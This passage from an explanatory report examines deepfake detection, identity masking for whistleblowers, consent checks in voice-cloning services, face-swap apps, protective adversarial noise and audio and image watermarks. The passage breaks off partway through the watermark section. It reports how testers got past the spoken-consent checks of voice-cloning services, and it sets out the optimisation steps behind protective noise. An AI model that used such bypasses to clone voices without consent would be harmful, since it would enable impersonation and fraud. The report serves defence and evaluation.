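Relying on the publisher also has weaknesses. The makers of the Connolly video copied a trusted broadcaster's set and staff, and somebody could copy a broadcaster's masked interviews in the same way. Viewers can check for the story on the broadcaster's own site, as Scannell did. A genuine publisher can also be deceived. According to Ahmed, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and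 medium-sized news outlets. An editor who accepts an already masked recording of a witness by email could be deceived in the same way.

The broadcaster should therefore meet the clerk, check her staff pass and tell viewers exactly what it altered and what it verified. It could also let an editor from another newsroom watch the original footage. Each of these steps carries a risk, because every extra person who knows her identity could reveal it. Publishing details can also expose her. If the broadcaster says she was in the room when the contractor called in March, viewers can judge how she knows about the envelopes, but the ministry can check who was there. Bank records of the contractor's withdrawals, obtained from someone else, would be safer evidence, because viewers could weigh them without learning anything about her.

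## Training deepfake detectors on masked and invented people

A deepfake detector learns from examples of genuine and altered recordings. Masked recordings seem convenient for training because they are known to have been altered by software and, if the mask works, nobody can recognise the people in them. Recordings of invented people seem even better, since no real person has to consent. Researchers have tried both, and the results depend mostly on how the recordings are labelled.

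### How a detector learns

Developers collect genuine clips and altered ones, and label every clip. For video, software usually crops the face from each frame, and a network gives a probability p that the face is fake. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss called cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for an altered clip and 0 for a genuine one. If the network gives an altered clip a 0.9 probability of being altered, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and training corrects the network more strongly.

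The network learns to use any difference between the genuine and fake examples, because nobody tells it what a fake looks like. King writes that the genuine recordings in two widely used speech collections tended to have longer silences at the start and end than the fakes. A detector can score well on such data by measuring silence, but a fraudster can fool it by adding silence to a fake recording.

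Researchers usually score detectors of fake faces by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector below 50% tends to rank genuine clips as more suspicious than fakes.

### Whose faces are in the data

Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, compared seven earlier collections of face swaps. In four of them, including the widely used FaceForensics++, they counted no one who had agreed to the use of their images. Much of the footage came from YouTube. A fifth had 100 consenting participants, but its makers put those people's faces into videos from the internet.

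For the challenge, Facebook instead hired 3,426 actors who agreed to let software alter their faces. Each recorded about 14 videos, indoors and outdoors and without professional lighting, because a harmful deepfake may show an ordinary person in an ordinary place. The team made 104,500 fake clips from the resulting 38 days of footage, though its comparison with other collections lists only 960 subjects for the finished set. The team called for future collections to get agreement from everyone shown.

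Many developers still work without the consent of the people in their data. FaceForensics++ remained the usual training set for face detectors in 2026. In-the-Wild, a common test for speech detectors, consists of online clips of 58 celebrities and politicians, according to *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026). People also have little control over their data once it has been collected. Jain, Memon and Togelius point out in *A Dataless FaceSwap Detection Approach Using Synthetic Images* (2022) that someone who deletes a video cannot find the collections that copied it, and that removing its influence from a trained model is close to impossible. Padhi, Kumar and colleagues add in *De-Fake* (2025) that stored faces may reach people who have no right to them.

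### What masked recordings can contribute

Masked recordings can serve as labelled fakes. A hospital that swaps the faces in 500 video consultations knows that every clip is altered and which program altered it. But if the genuine clips come from news programmes, the network may learn to label any clip of a consulting room as fake. The usual remedy is to train on pairs of an altered picture and its original, so that only the alteration differs. With masked patients or witnesses, though, the hospital or broadcaster must not hand over the originals.

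Developers also need consent from the people in these recordings. The ministry clerk agreed to a disguised broadcast, not to having her interview copied into a training set. Programs such as FaceTracer can sometimes identify the person underneath a swap, so the masked clip could still reveal who she is.

Masking is more useful for sharing sensitive recordings with people who want to train other kinds of software. *DisguisOR* (2023) describes a method that puts realistic faces on staff in operating-room images. In easy scenes, a program that locates faces lost only 2% of its precision on the altered images, while blurring and pixelation damaged its results far more. But a program that tracks body joints became slightly worse at finding hips, although the method had changed only the heads.

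Developers can also avoid using recordings of real patients and witnesses by generating invented people and swapping faces between them, as Jain and colleagues did.

### Why a masked clip must not count as genuine

A developer short of genuine hospital footage might label masked consultations "genuine", since the words, gestures and room are all real. An experiment in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) shows how this would affect a detector.

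To make a self-blended image, software copies a photo, changes the copy slightly and pastes its face back onto the original. The person stays the same and no AI generates any of the image, but the edge of the pasted area leaves the same kind of trace as a face swap. Researchers trained a detector on 720 genuine examples and 2,880 fakes from FaceForensics++, then added 720 self-blended images, labelled either "fake" or "genuine". They tested it on 15 collections.

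| Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ alone | 89.3% |
| With self-blends labelled "fake" | 91.1% |
| With self-blends labelled "genuine" | 82.8% |

Training with the wrong label made the detector less sensitive to the edge left by pasting, one of the most useful signs of a fake. A masked face has the same kind of edge and also carries traces of the generator, so labelling masked faces "genuine" would probably harm the detector at least as much.

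It therefore seems odd that Jain and colleagues could use generated faces as their "genuine" class. Their method works because the generator leaves its traces in both classes:

"genuine" class = traces of the face generator

"fake" class = traces of the face generator + traces of the swap

If the genuine and fake training clips both show generated faces, only the swap separates them, so the detector has to learn to detect the swap. This fails with masked clips, because both classes would then contain traces of a swap. A detector trained on generated faces also learns that such faces are genuine, so it will probably miss a wholly invented portrait.

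### Jain, Memon and Togelius, 2022

Jain and colleagues trained their detector in four steps.

1. StyleGAN3, a face generator, produced a fresh batch of invented faces for each round of training, so they had no collection to store.
2. A face swapper put each face in the batch onto its neighbour. They used SimSwap in some runs and SberSwap in others.
3. An image-recognition network called Xception learned to separate the untouched invented faces from the swapped ones.
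4. In a further experiment, they continued the training with 12,000 real photos from Flickr.

For comparison, they trained the same network on real Flickr photos and swaps made from them. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on the celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ, which none of the detectors had trained on. Each column covers detectors trained and tested on the same swapper.

| Training pictures | SimSwap | SberSwap |
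|---|---|---|
| Real | 74.4% | 93.4% |
| Invented | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Invented, then 12,000 real | 91.7% | 98.8% |

Training on invented faces gave clearly better results with one swapper and clearly worse results with the other. With both swappers, adding real photos gave better results than using invented faces alone. The detector trained on invented faces was about 99% accurate on Flickr photos altered with the same swapper as in training, but that test is easy because StyleGAN3 was also trained on the Flickr collection. When trained only on SimSwap, the detector was 88.0% accurate on SberSwap pictures from Flickr.

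The detector trained on real photos with SimSwap was only 74.4% accurate, whether the altered test pictures came from SimSwap or SberSwap. The matching scores suggest that it caught nearly all the swaps and made its mistakes on the genuine portraits, which were the same in both tests. If half of the test pictures were genuine, it would have wrongly flagged about half of those. Training on invented faces may have helped by making the detector less likely to flag genuine portraits.

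Jain and colleagues also measured bias as the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups of people. Another program had estimated each person's ethnicity, gender and age.

| Training pictures | Ethnicity gap | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, SimSwap | 22.3 points | 15.8 points | 33.8 points |
| Invented then real, SimSwap | 7.3 points | 3.8 points | 37.0 points |
| Real, SberSwap | 10.5 points | 5.4 points | 28.1 points |
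| Invented then real, SberSwap | 2.0 points | 0.9 points | 22.2 points |

The gaps for ethnicity and gender shrank a lot. The age figures are unreliable because two of the age groups had only 16 and 9 people. Jain and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the invented faces, but the less biased detector had also trained on 12,000 real photos, and they give no bias figures for invented faces alone. That detector was also more accurate overall, and a detector that is right 98.8% of the time can have only small gaps between large groups.

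The word "dataless" in their title also overstates the privacy benefit, because StyleGAN3 learned to generate faces from photos of real Flickr users, and both swappers learned from a large collection of real faces. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such origins remain detectable. They examined face recognisers trained on 11 sets of invented faces and correctly identified which set each had used every time. In 54.5% of cases they also identified which of seven real collections had trained the generator, compared with about 14% by guessing. This shows that invented faces carry information about the real ones behind them, but not that anyone could recover a particular Flickr user's face, since the attack identifies collections rather than individuals.

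### Face detectors that make their own fakes

Since 2022, the best results have come from training on a simpler kind of fake, made by slightly altering genuine pictures. Yermakov and colleagues trained a detector on 25,000 real photos and self-blended versions of them, without any deepfakes. It averaged 91.3% AUROC on 15 collections, compared with 90.4% for the best earlier detector, which was trained on FaceForensics++ fakes.

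Their results also show that a detector trained on a single source of fakes can do poorly on others. A detector trained on one recent collection, DeepSpeak v2, scored 99.6% on that collection but averaged 67.6% on the others. When they replaced the collection's fakes with self-blended images made from the same genuine videos, the average rose to 90.0%. A broadcaster's archive of interviews all masked with one program would be a similarly narrow source.

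Self-blending trains a detector to find pasted edges, so the detector fails on fakes that have none. It scored only 55.0% on fakes made with LivePortrait, a program that animates a still portrait. To address this, the same team's *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, November 2026) trains a detector on two kinds of altered frame, which they call twins.

To make a reconstruction twin, they pass a genuine frame through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Many recent generators finish with a similar rebuilding step, which leaves faint traces over the whole picture. They then put the original pixels back in random places, using a mask M that is 1 where the real pixels return:

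twin = M × genuine frame + (1 − M) × rebuilt frame

A blob twin is a copy with altered contrast and colour and reduced sharpness, blended with the original through a soft round mask. Neither kind of twin changes who is in the picture. The table shows how versions of the detector did on swaps and other pasted faces, on faces in wholly generated frames, and on all 19 test collections together.

| Altered pictures in training | Pasted faces | Wholly generated | All 19 |
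|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ fakes and both twins | 97.9% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Both twins | 96.1% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| FaceForensics++ fakes only | 96.6% | 70.9% | 85.7% |
| Blob twins only | 97.2% | 73.4% | 86.8% |
| Reconstruction twins only | 64.9% | 91.4% | 75.7% |

The best of 15 earlier detectors averaged 87.4%. The new detector's score fell by less than two points when it was trained without any ready-made deepfakes, so masked recordings would add little as a source of fakes for training. A collection of recordings masked with a new program would mainly be useful for testing whether detectors can catch that program's output.

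Developers who train on twins never put one person's face on another's body, but they still need genuine pictures of real people, and those pictures are now the privacy problem. Most of TwinD's 7,652 genuine frames came from the YouTube videos in FaceForensics++. The rest came from a second collection with more varied people, cameras and lighting, and removing them lowered the detector's score by 1.8 points.

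Invented people can't fill this gap. A detector of wholly generated faces must learn that a generator's traces mean "fake", and Jain and colleagues' method would teach it the opposite. The detector described in *μFlow* (2026) depends on genuine pictures even more, because it trains only on real faces.

However, getting consent for enough real photos may be manageable. In the self-blending study, adding more real photos stopped helping much after about 5,000, as long as they came from varied sources, and Facebook hired 3,426 actors for a single challenge.

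### Fakes from commercial tools

A detector with a high average score on research collections may still fail on the fakes people actually post. In *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) used nine commercial online services to build RedFace, a collection of more than 60,000 fake pictures and 1,000 videos, starting from photos of 1,023 celebrities. They didn't know what method most of the services used.

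Xception, the network Jain and colleagues used, scored 99.9% on FaceForensics++ after training on it. On RedFace it scored 36.5% for face swaps, 50.2% for generated faces, 58.9% for edited features such as added glasses, and 71.1% for facial reenactment. Another detector, UFD, scored 80.9% on face swaps but 10.8% on generated faces, which means it nearly always rated the generated face as less likely to be fake than the real one.

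Compression made detection even harder. DIRE, a detector designed for images from diffusion models, scored 99.8% on lightly compressed reenactments and 35.7% on heavily compressed ones. Pictures on social media are often compressed several times.

TwinD, a newer detector, scored 92.3% on RedFace, against 79.4% for the best of the 15 earlier detectors. It still loses accuracy when pictures are noisy or very small, because its developers didn't train it on such pictures.

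### Speech detectors

Speech detectors, too, have the most trouble with fakes made by unfamiliar methods, according to King's 2025 review (with minor revisions in November 2026). King reports that deepfakes found on the internet were much harder to detect than those made for research contests. Some detectors even missed speech from programs whose output they had been trained on, after trivial changes such as a different random starting number. King also says that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

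*AUDETER* (2025) presents a large dataset meant to solve the problem. It has 3 million synthetic clips, over 4,500 hours in all, made with 11 text-to-speech programs and 10 vocoders, which turn a compact description of speech into sound. Existing detectors performed poorly on it. A detector trained on it reached a low EER of 1.87% on In-the-Wild, though the speakers in that test are all public figures.

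Speech researchers also make fakes from genuine recordings. King describes CodecFake, a collection made by compressing natural speech with neural audio codecs and rebuilding it, which is the speech counterpart of a reconstruction twin. A detector trained on the collection did well on a text-to-speech program that was not in its training data, because that program also used a codec. But King expects such codecs to spread to ordinary internet calls and online video, and a detector that looks for codec traces would then flag genuine speech as fake.

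*Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026) reports that a detector with an error rate below 1% on one collection of recordings can have a rate twenty times higher on another. Dar and Ross attribute part of this difference to collections in which some speakers appear mostly in genuine recordings and others mostly in synthetic ones, so the detector partly learns to recognize the speakers.

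Masked speech could easily create this fault. If a broadcaster converts every witness to one volunteer's voice, and a developer labels all those interviews "fake", the detector may learn to treat that voice as a sign of fakery and flag the volunteer's own phone calls. To avoid this, developers would also need genuine recordings of the volunteer, or masked speech that uses many different volunteers' voices.

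Training data also needs varied genuine speech. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, say that most collections contain one style of genuine speech, often clean reading aloud. They therefore tested more than 150 speech synthesisers against nine types of genuine speech. A detector trained only on audiobook readers may treat a genuine recording of a nervous witness in a car as an anomaly.

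### Honest masks set off the alarm

A good detector should flag the clerk's masked interview, since her face and voice are synthetic. *A Tandem Framework Balancing Privacy and Security for Voice User Interfaces* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2021) tested how often detectors flag masked speech. The study ran 36 versions of a detector, trained to protect voice-recognition systems from fake speech, on recordings from five voice-masking systems not encountered in training.

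In 30 of the 36 versions, the EER for telling masked speech from genuine speech was below 10% for every masking system, and the lowest was 0.13%. The worst version did no better than chance on one of the systems. Aloufi and colleagues suspect that the detectors recognised traces of the vocoder, which all five masking systems needed to produce sound. They tested older masking systems, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones, but newer detectors also look for traces of such components.

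This is a problem for anyone who masks their voice before using a phone service. In the arrangement that Aloufi and colleagues studied, the detector screens calls before they reach a speaker recogniser. It blocks masked callers even if the service has no need to know who is calling.

They suggest that a user and a service could agree on one masking tool. The gate would then admit speech from that tool and block all other altered speech. This is much safer if the tool produces only invented voices, because a fraudster could use a tool that copies any donor's voice to get past the gate as a customer.

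Deepfake detectors flag even milder changes. Yermakov and colleagues brightened the faces in 178 genuine videos by 10% and pasted them back with a sharp edge. The detector GenD separated the edited videos from the originals with an AUROC above 96%, though neither set had been altered with AI. With a soft edge, the face had to be 60% brighter for similar results. Ordinary colour correction could therefore cause a genuine interview to be flagged as a deepfake.

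A third label, "honest mask", wouldn't solve the problem. The clerk's disguise and a fraudster's may come from the same program. They differ in the donor and in what the audience knows, and neither shows in the edges or textures of the face. A network trained with three labels would probably learn which programs or settings the honest examples came from. Developers also shouldn't make masks that evade detectors, because fraudsters would use them too, and the clerk's disguise can hide her identity even if it is detectable as a disguise.

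### One million clips

Even without masks, rare fakes make alarms unreliable. Suppose a platform receives one million clips, of which 1,000 are deceptive fakes, and its detector is right 99% of the time on both fakes and genuine clips:

fakes flagged = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

genuine clips flagged = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or 9%, concern a real fake. (A program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure here.)

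Now suppose that 5,000 of the million clips are honest masks, such as witness interviews, patient videos and converted voices. The number is only illustrative, but masks could become far more common than fakes. *My Face My Choice* (2022) proposes a social network that would show viewers an invented face for anyone who hasn't given them access to the real one. The table shows the effect of the 5,000 masks and of a much better detector.

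| | 99% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive fakes flagged | 990 | 1,000 |
| Honest masks flagged | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Unaltered clips flagged | 9,940 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are deceptive | 6.2% | 16.4% |

Without the masks, the better detector would be right in 91% of its alarms. With them, it can never do better than about 17%, because it flags five honest masks for every deceptive fake:

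1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000) = 16.7%

More accurate detectors therefore solve the problem of false alarms on unaltered clips but not the problem of honest masks.

The published AUROC scores don't show how well a detector would work on a platform, because each score compares clips within only one collection. *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection* (2026) proposes comparing genuine clips from one collection with fakes from another. Suppose a detector gives genuine studio clips a score of 0.1 and studio fakes 0.5, but genuine phone clips 0.6 and phone fakes 0.9. Its AUROC is 100% on each collection, yet no single threshold works for both, because one low enough to catch the studio fakes also flags every genuine phone clip.

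Courts face the same difficulty with a single recording. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a paper on forensic voice examiners and synthetic speech, warns that deepfake detectors are not ready-made forensic tests.

A platform could treat a detector's alarm as evidence only that a clip has been altered, and then check separately whether it impersonates somebody. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* reports that an ordinary speaker recogniser, trained only on real speech, separated genuine from fake clips of the 58 public figures in In-the-Wild with an average AUC of 91%. Padhi and colleagues propose a similar check for faces, which compares a suspect picture with a genuine photo of the person it appears to show. A clip of the deputy minister would fail the check if the face or voice didn't match closely enough. The clerk's interview wouldn't be flagged as impersonation, because her invented face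 and voice aren't presented as anyone's.

These comparisons need genuine photos or recordings of everyone they protect, which again raises the question of consent. They also don't work against the political rival's masked actress, because she isn't impersonating anyone.

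## Consent checks, restricted access and marks on altered media

A deepfake detector examines a recording after it is made, but other safeguards act sooner. A voice service can check that the donor agreed before it copies a voice, a developer can limit who gets a program, and people can alter their own photos so that face swappers copy them badly. A program can also mark its output for other software to recognise later. Developers designed these measures mostly with fraudsters in mind, but the measures also affect the ministry clerk, who has to choose a donor, run a program and publish an altered video.

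### Asking the donor first

The simplest consent check is a box that the customer ticks to confirm that the donor agreed. It stops nobody who is willing to lie. A stronger check makes the donor take part:

1. The service shows a sentence of consent, ideally with some random words in it.
2. The donor reads the sentence aloud.
3. A speech recogniser checks the words. An old interview will fail, because the donor never said that sentence in it.
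4. A speaker recogniser compares the reading with the voice sample that the customer wants to copy. If a stranger reads the sentence, the two voices should not match.

Step 4 is only as accurate as the speaker recogniser. Suppose it wrongly accepts 4.6% of strangers, which was the error rate on unmasked speech in the 2024 VoicePrivacy contest. If a fraudster reads the sentence ten times and each try is independent, his chance of passing at least once is:

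1 − 0.954^10 = 0.38, or 38%

The true figure for one man would be lower, because the recogniser compares the same two voices each time, so his tries are not independent. A service should still limit the number of tries or set a stricter threshold, though a stricter threshold will turn away more genuine donors.

The American organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and published the results in March 2025. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), presented to a US Senate subcommittee, describes the test. The testers tried to copy a colleague's voice from recordings publicly available online, and four of the six products let them do it easily.

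| Product | Check on the donor's consent | Name or email enough to open an account? |
|---|---|---|
| Descript | Set statement, spoken aloud | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Set phrase, recorded live | No |
| ElevenLabs | Tick box or similar | No |
| Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Tick box or similar | Yes |

Of the two spoken checks, only Descript's was somewhat effective, and testers easily got round Resemble AI's, according to NBC Miami. In an earlier test, researchers got past the spoken statements at Descript and two other companies by using voices they had cloned elsewhere, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. A service that is careless about consent therefore weakens the check at every other service, unless the others also test whether the consent statement is synthetic.

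Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* lists other safeguards that ElevenLabs had: customer screening, a spoken test, signed records attached to the audio and a block on copying public figures. But that block does not protect an ordinary employee like the one whose voice the testers copied.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called on companies to add a technical check that the speaker has consented. Progress since then looks patchy. The Consumer Federation of America has filed a complaint alleging that Speechify doesn't verify customers' identities and lets them certify consent themselves. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) still describes consent procedures, watermarks and provenance tracking as measures that people are exploring.

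Consent checks can vary even within one product. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech system, released in November, with two grades of voice cloning. For a professional clone, the donor must read aloud live, the software must match the reading to the sample, and the donor must separately agree to that comparison. For an instant clone, the customer only has to state that the donor consented. The developers admit that nothing except this statement prevents misuse of instant clones. They store the statement with the voice, which may help a victim prove that the customer lied.

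If a volunteer lends the clerk a voice, the volunteer can read the consent sentence, and the service never has to learn who will use the voice. An invented voice needs no consent because it belongs to nobody, and Alania-2 comes with such voices. Descript's arrangement in 2025 would have suited a witness fairly well, because it checked the donor's consent but asked customers for little information about themselves. A service that lets customers copy only their own voice would be useless to the clerk, since she needs to sound like someone else.

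Checks on the customer are more dangerous. Brookman recommends that companies collect names, email addresses and credit card details to trace fraudulent audio to its maker. If the clerk masked her own interview on such a service, the company would hold her name, card details and undisguised voice together. Brookman also recommends software that blocks phrases typical of scams. The company would have to analyse her testimony to apply it, and an interview about contractors and envelopes of cash might well trigger it. She would be safer if the broadcaster did the masking under its own name, preferably on its own computers.

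### Face-swapping apps

In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested whether phone apps would put a clothed person's face onto a nude body. People use such apps to make sexual images of classmates and others they know. The researchers searched Apple's and Google's stores for "face swap", found 420 apps, and tested the 155 that would combine any two pictures a user supplied. They used AI-generated faces and bodies, so no real person appeared in the images.

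Of the 155 apps, 109 made the images without restriction, 16 refused some of them and 30 (19%) refused all of them, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. The unrestricted share was 80% in Apple's store and 59% in Google's. Each app was tested on only four pairs of pictures, so some of the 30 might have complied in a longer test.

None of the apps presented itself as a tool for making nude images, which makes them hard for the stores to find, though most had no specific rule against making such images in their terms of service. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps that advertised the ability to undress people after researchers and the broadcaster CNBC contacted them, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online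 harm, reports that such apps were easy to find in both stores in March 2026 but no longer appeared for the same search terms by June. Removing apps based on what they advertise misses ordinary face swappers with the same ability, so Daffalla and colleagues want platforms and lawmakers to require safety filters in all face-swapping apps.

A nudity filter checks the picture that receives the face, but not whether the donor agreed. It would have let through a clip of the deputy minister in a suit. It would not hinder the clerk, but it could stop a dermatologist from putting an invented face on a photograph of a patient's bare chest. Hospitals would need a different tool, or a version without the filter for approved staff.

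### Withholding the program

Developers can also restrict who gets a program or its output. *Alania-2* is available only through its developers' service, because they haven't released the model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run. The developers can therefore apply their checks to each request to copy a voice.

For *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of software that works out who said what, researchers made synthetic speech in real people's voices without asking the speakers. The licences on the original recordings allowed research use, but the researchers point out that such a licence isn't consent to put new sentences in somebody's voice. They therefore give the synthetic speech only to approved non-commercial researchers, who must agree not to pass it on, impersonate the speakers or try to identify them.

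The agreement limits what happens after the cloning, but it doesn't make up for the missing consent. It also binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't restrict someone who finds a signatory's leaked copy.

Restricted access works best for a program that is clearly better than anything already public. InSwapper, SimSwap and XTTSv2 are already on many people's computers, and nobody can withdraw them. A restriction also achieves little if the developers publish the training code, as ALADDIN's did. Users of open code can also delete a consent check or filter. Withholding a new program may still delay the spread of a new ability, such as a convincing live swap, and give banks time to change their identity checks.

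Vetting suits a broadcaster or hospital, which can show who it is and why it needs the tool. A whistleblower acting alone would have to tell strangers the same things to get software that hides her identity. She can use an open program without creating an account or sending her recording to anyone, so the tools that developers control least are the safest for her. Tools that accept only invented faces or voices as donors ease this conflict, because developers can publish them with much less risk of helping an impersonator.

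### Protective noise

People who don't want to become donors can add protective noise to their photos before posting them. The noise is too faint to notice, but it makes a face swapper compute the wrong identity embedding. The swapper still produces a clean picture, but the picture shows someone else.

Earlier tools mostly tried to spoil the finished picture, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FaceSwapGuard* that visibly damaged pictures could still match the victim, sometimes with a higher score than undamaged ones. Some earlier tools also protected the wrong photo. They altered the one that receives the new face, and an attacker could choose a different one.

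FaceSwapGuard looks for an altered photo x′ whose embedding is as far as possible from that of the original photo x:

make D(F(x′), F(x)) as large as possible

with no pixel value changed by more than ε

D(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b) + average squared difference between a and b

F is a public face recogniser that stands in for the unknown one inside the attacker's program. (The full version also compares the recogniser's last few internal layers.) The search goes as follows:

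1. The software adds small random changes to the photo.
2. It blurs, crops or resizes the altered copy at random, as a face swapper might.
3. It works out, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase or decrease would move the embedding further from the original.
4. It changes every value slightly in that direction and cuts back any change larger than ε.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times.

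Changes this small can work because there are so many of them. A colour photo 224 pixels square contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose, for simplicity, that each value affects one number in the embedding equally strongly. If every value changes by 5 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the total is about √150,528 × 5, or 388 × 5. If every change pushes that number the same way, the total is 150,528 × 5, which is 388 times as large. The two altered photos look about equally noisy to a person.

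Wang and colleagues tested the method with 100 celebrities as donors. They used two face swappers, FaceShifter and SimSwap, to put each donor's face onto ten other pictures, then used three commercial services to check whether the result matched the donor. The table gives the share that matched, as a range across the two swappers.

| Service | No protection | Noise made with ArcFace | Noise made with FaceNet |
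|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 91.6–94.4% | 0% | 0–0.1% |
| Tencent | 95.4–97.9% | 1.7–5.2% | 2.1–12.2% |
| Face++ | 99.3–99.9% | 2.5–6.7% | 3.6–16.7% |

The FaceNet column is the better guide to real use. ArcFace probably did better because it resembles the recognisers inside the two swappers, and a person protecting a photo can't count on that resemblance. The researchers limited the noise to 9 on a scale of 0 to 255 for these figures, and say that some of it may be visible at that level. Noise below 7 is invisible but gives weaker protection.

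The noise clearly protects against a bank's face-matching software, but it is less certain to stop a swap from fooling a human viewer. Wang and colleagues used an automatic measure of how different two pictures look, and the difference between swap and donor rose only from 0.543 to 0.549 for FaceShifter and from 0.537 to 0.540 for SimSwap. These scores are weak evidence that a friend would no longer recognise the victim.

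Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Fake Vaccine*, trained a generator to make noise that would both damage the face-swapped picture and give it the wrong identity. They adjusted the balance between these two aims during training. They also trained the generator against more than one face swapper, so that the noise would work on programs not used in training.

Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ID-Eraser*, redraw the whole photo instead of searching for changes pixel by pixel. Their software first computes the person's embedding e and shifts it slightly:

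e′ = e + 0.05 × Δ

A small network outputs the shift Δ, whose entries lie between −1 and 1. A generator then redraws the photo from the original picture and e′. During training, one loss pushes the redrawn photo's embedding away from the original's, while three others keep the photo looking real and like the original. Increasing the shift by raising the factor from 0.05 to 0.1 brought swaps made with SimSwap closer to the donor again and made the photos look worse on most measures.

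Across five face swappers, the average similarity between the donor and the swapped face fell from 76 to 36 out of 100 on Tencent's service and from 84 to 54 on Baidu's. The protection worked better against SimSwap (47 on Baidu) than against InfoSwap (61). These averages don't show how many swaps would still pass as a match, which matters to fraud victims.

Both teams checked whether ordinary damage removes the protection. FaceSwapGuard's match rates stayed low after blurring and compression. ID-Eraser's developers also added random noise and changed the brightness and contrast, and recognisers did no better at identifying the protected photos than before these changes. Social networks do this kind of damage to every upload. A determined attacker could do more, such as redrawing the photo with a generator or training a face swapper on protected photos, and the protection may not survive that.

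Attackers also gain an advantage over time, because the protective noise in a posted photo stays the same while face swappers keep changing. A face swapper needs only one picture, so someone with 39 protected photos online is hardly protected if a relative has posted one without the noise.

Voices have an equivalent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection*, add noise that makes recordings useless for training a text-to-speech program. If x is the recording, δ the noise and G the speech generator, they look for

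the δ that makes the error between G(x + δ) and x as small as possible

with δ too faint to hear. It seems odd to help the generator, but a network learns from its errors. If the noise has already made the error small, training has little left to correct, and the program learns about the noise instead of the voice. On a scale of how unclear the resulting speech was, where higher is worse, programs trained on unprotected recordings scored 21.94% and programs trained on protected ones scored 127.31%. Zhang and colleagues report that the protection also withstood noise reduction.

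This noise disrupts training, so a fraudster who fine-tunes a program on 50 recordings of a politician containing it would get poor results. It is less useful against the many newer cloning programs that copy a voice from a few seconds of speech without further training.

Protective noise doesn't hide the original person in a swapped video, so it can't replace the clerk's mask, but it may help her a little. When photos were protected with ID-Eraser, four recognisers correctly identified the person 30% of the time on average, down from 88%. If all the clerk's public photos carried such changes, it might be harder to match a trace in the masked interview to her online pictures. The ministry's own staff photo would be unaffected. A volunteer who lends her a face would have to supply unprotected pictures, or the swap would show an unknown third person.

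### How a watermark works

A simple watermark for sound uses a secret pattern with one entry, +1 or −1, for each sample in the recording:

marked recording = recording + 0.002 × pattern

Suppose the samples of the speech have a typical size of 0.1, so the watermark is fifty times weaker. To look for it, software multiplies the recording by the same pattern, sample by sample, and averages the results:

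score = average of (recording × pattern)

In an unmarked recording, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the score is close to 0. For a ten-second clip with 16,000 samples a second, the score's standard deviation is 0.1/√160,000 = 0.00025. In a marked clip, the watermark adds 0.002 to the score, or eight standard deviations, because each entry of the pattern multiplied by itself is 1.

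With an alarm threshold of five standard deviations, the software will wrongly flag about one unmarked clip in 3.5 million and miss about one marked clip in 740. That is about 0.3 expected false alarms per million unmarked clips. The detector that was right 99% of the time produced 9,990 false alarms on about the same number of genuine clips. Watermark software produces far fewer because it searches for a known pattern.

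Watermark detection is less reliable in short clips. With one second of sound, the standard deviation rises to 0.00079, so the watermark adds only 2.5 standard deviations and the same threshold misses nearly every marked clip.

Editing causes another problem, because the pattern has to line up with the recording. If someone trims the beginning, the software has to try every possible starting point. With 160,000 starting points and a threshold of five standard deviations, the chance of a false alarm on a single clip rises to almost 5%. A threshold of seven lowers it to about one in 5 million, but the software misses 16% of marked clips. Changing the speed does more harm. If a clip plays 1% faster, the pattern drifts out of place by one sample every 100 samples.

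Real systems use trained networks instead of a fixed pattern, but stretching or compressing a recording in time can still disrupt them. It disrupted Zheng and colleagues' watermark for masked interviews.

Image watermarks often carry a short message. One common design uses two networks that developers train together:

1. An embedding network takes a picture and a message of, say, 48 bits, and adds a faint pattern that depends on both.
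2. During training, software compresses, crops and resizes the marked pictures, so that the networks learn a pattern that survives such changes.
3. A reading network looks at a picture and gives its best guess for each of the 48 bits.
4. The software counts how many bits agree with the known message and raises an alarm if at least 41 do.

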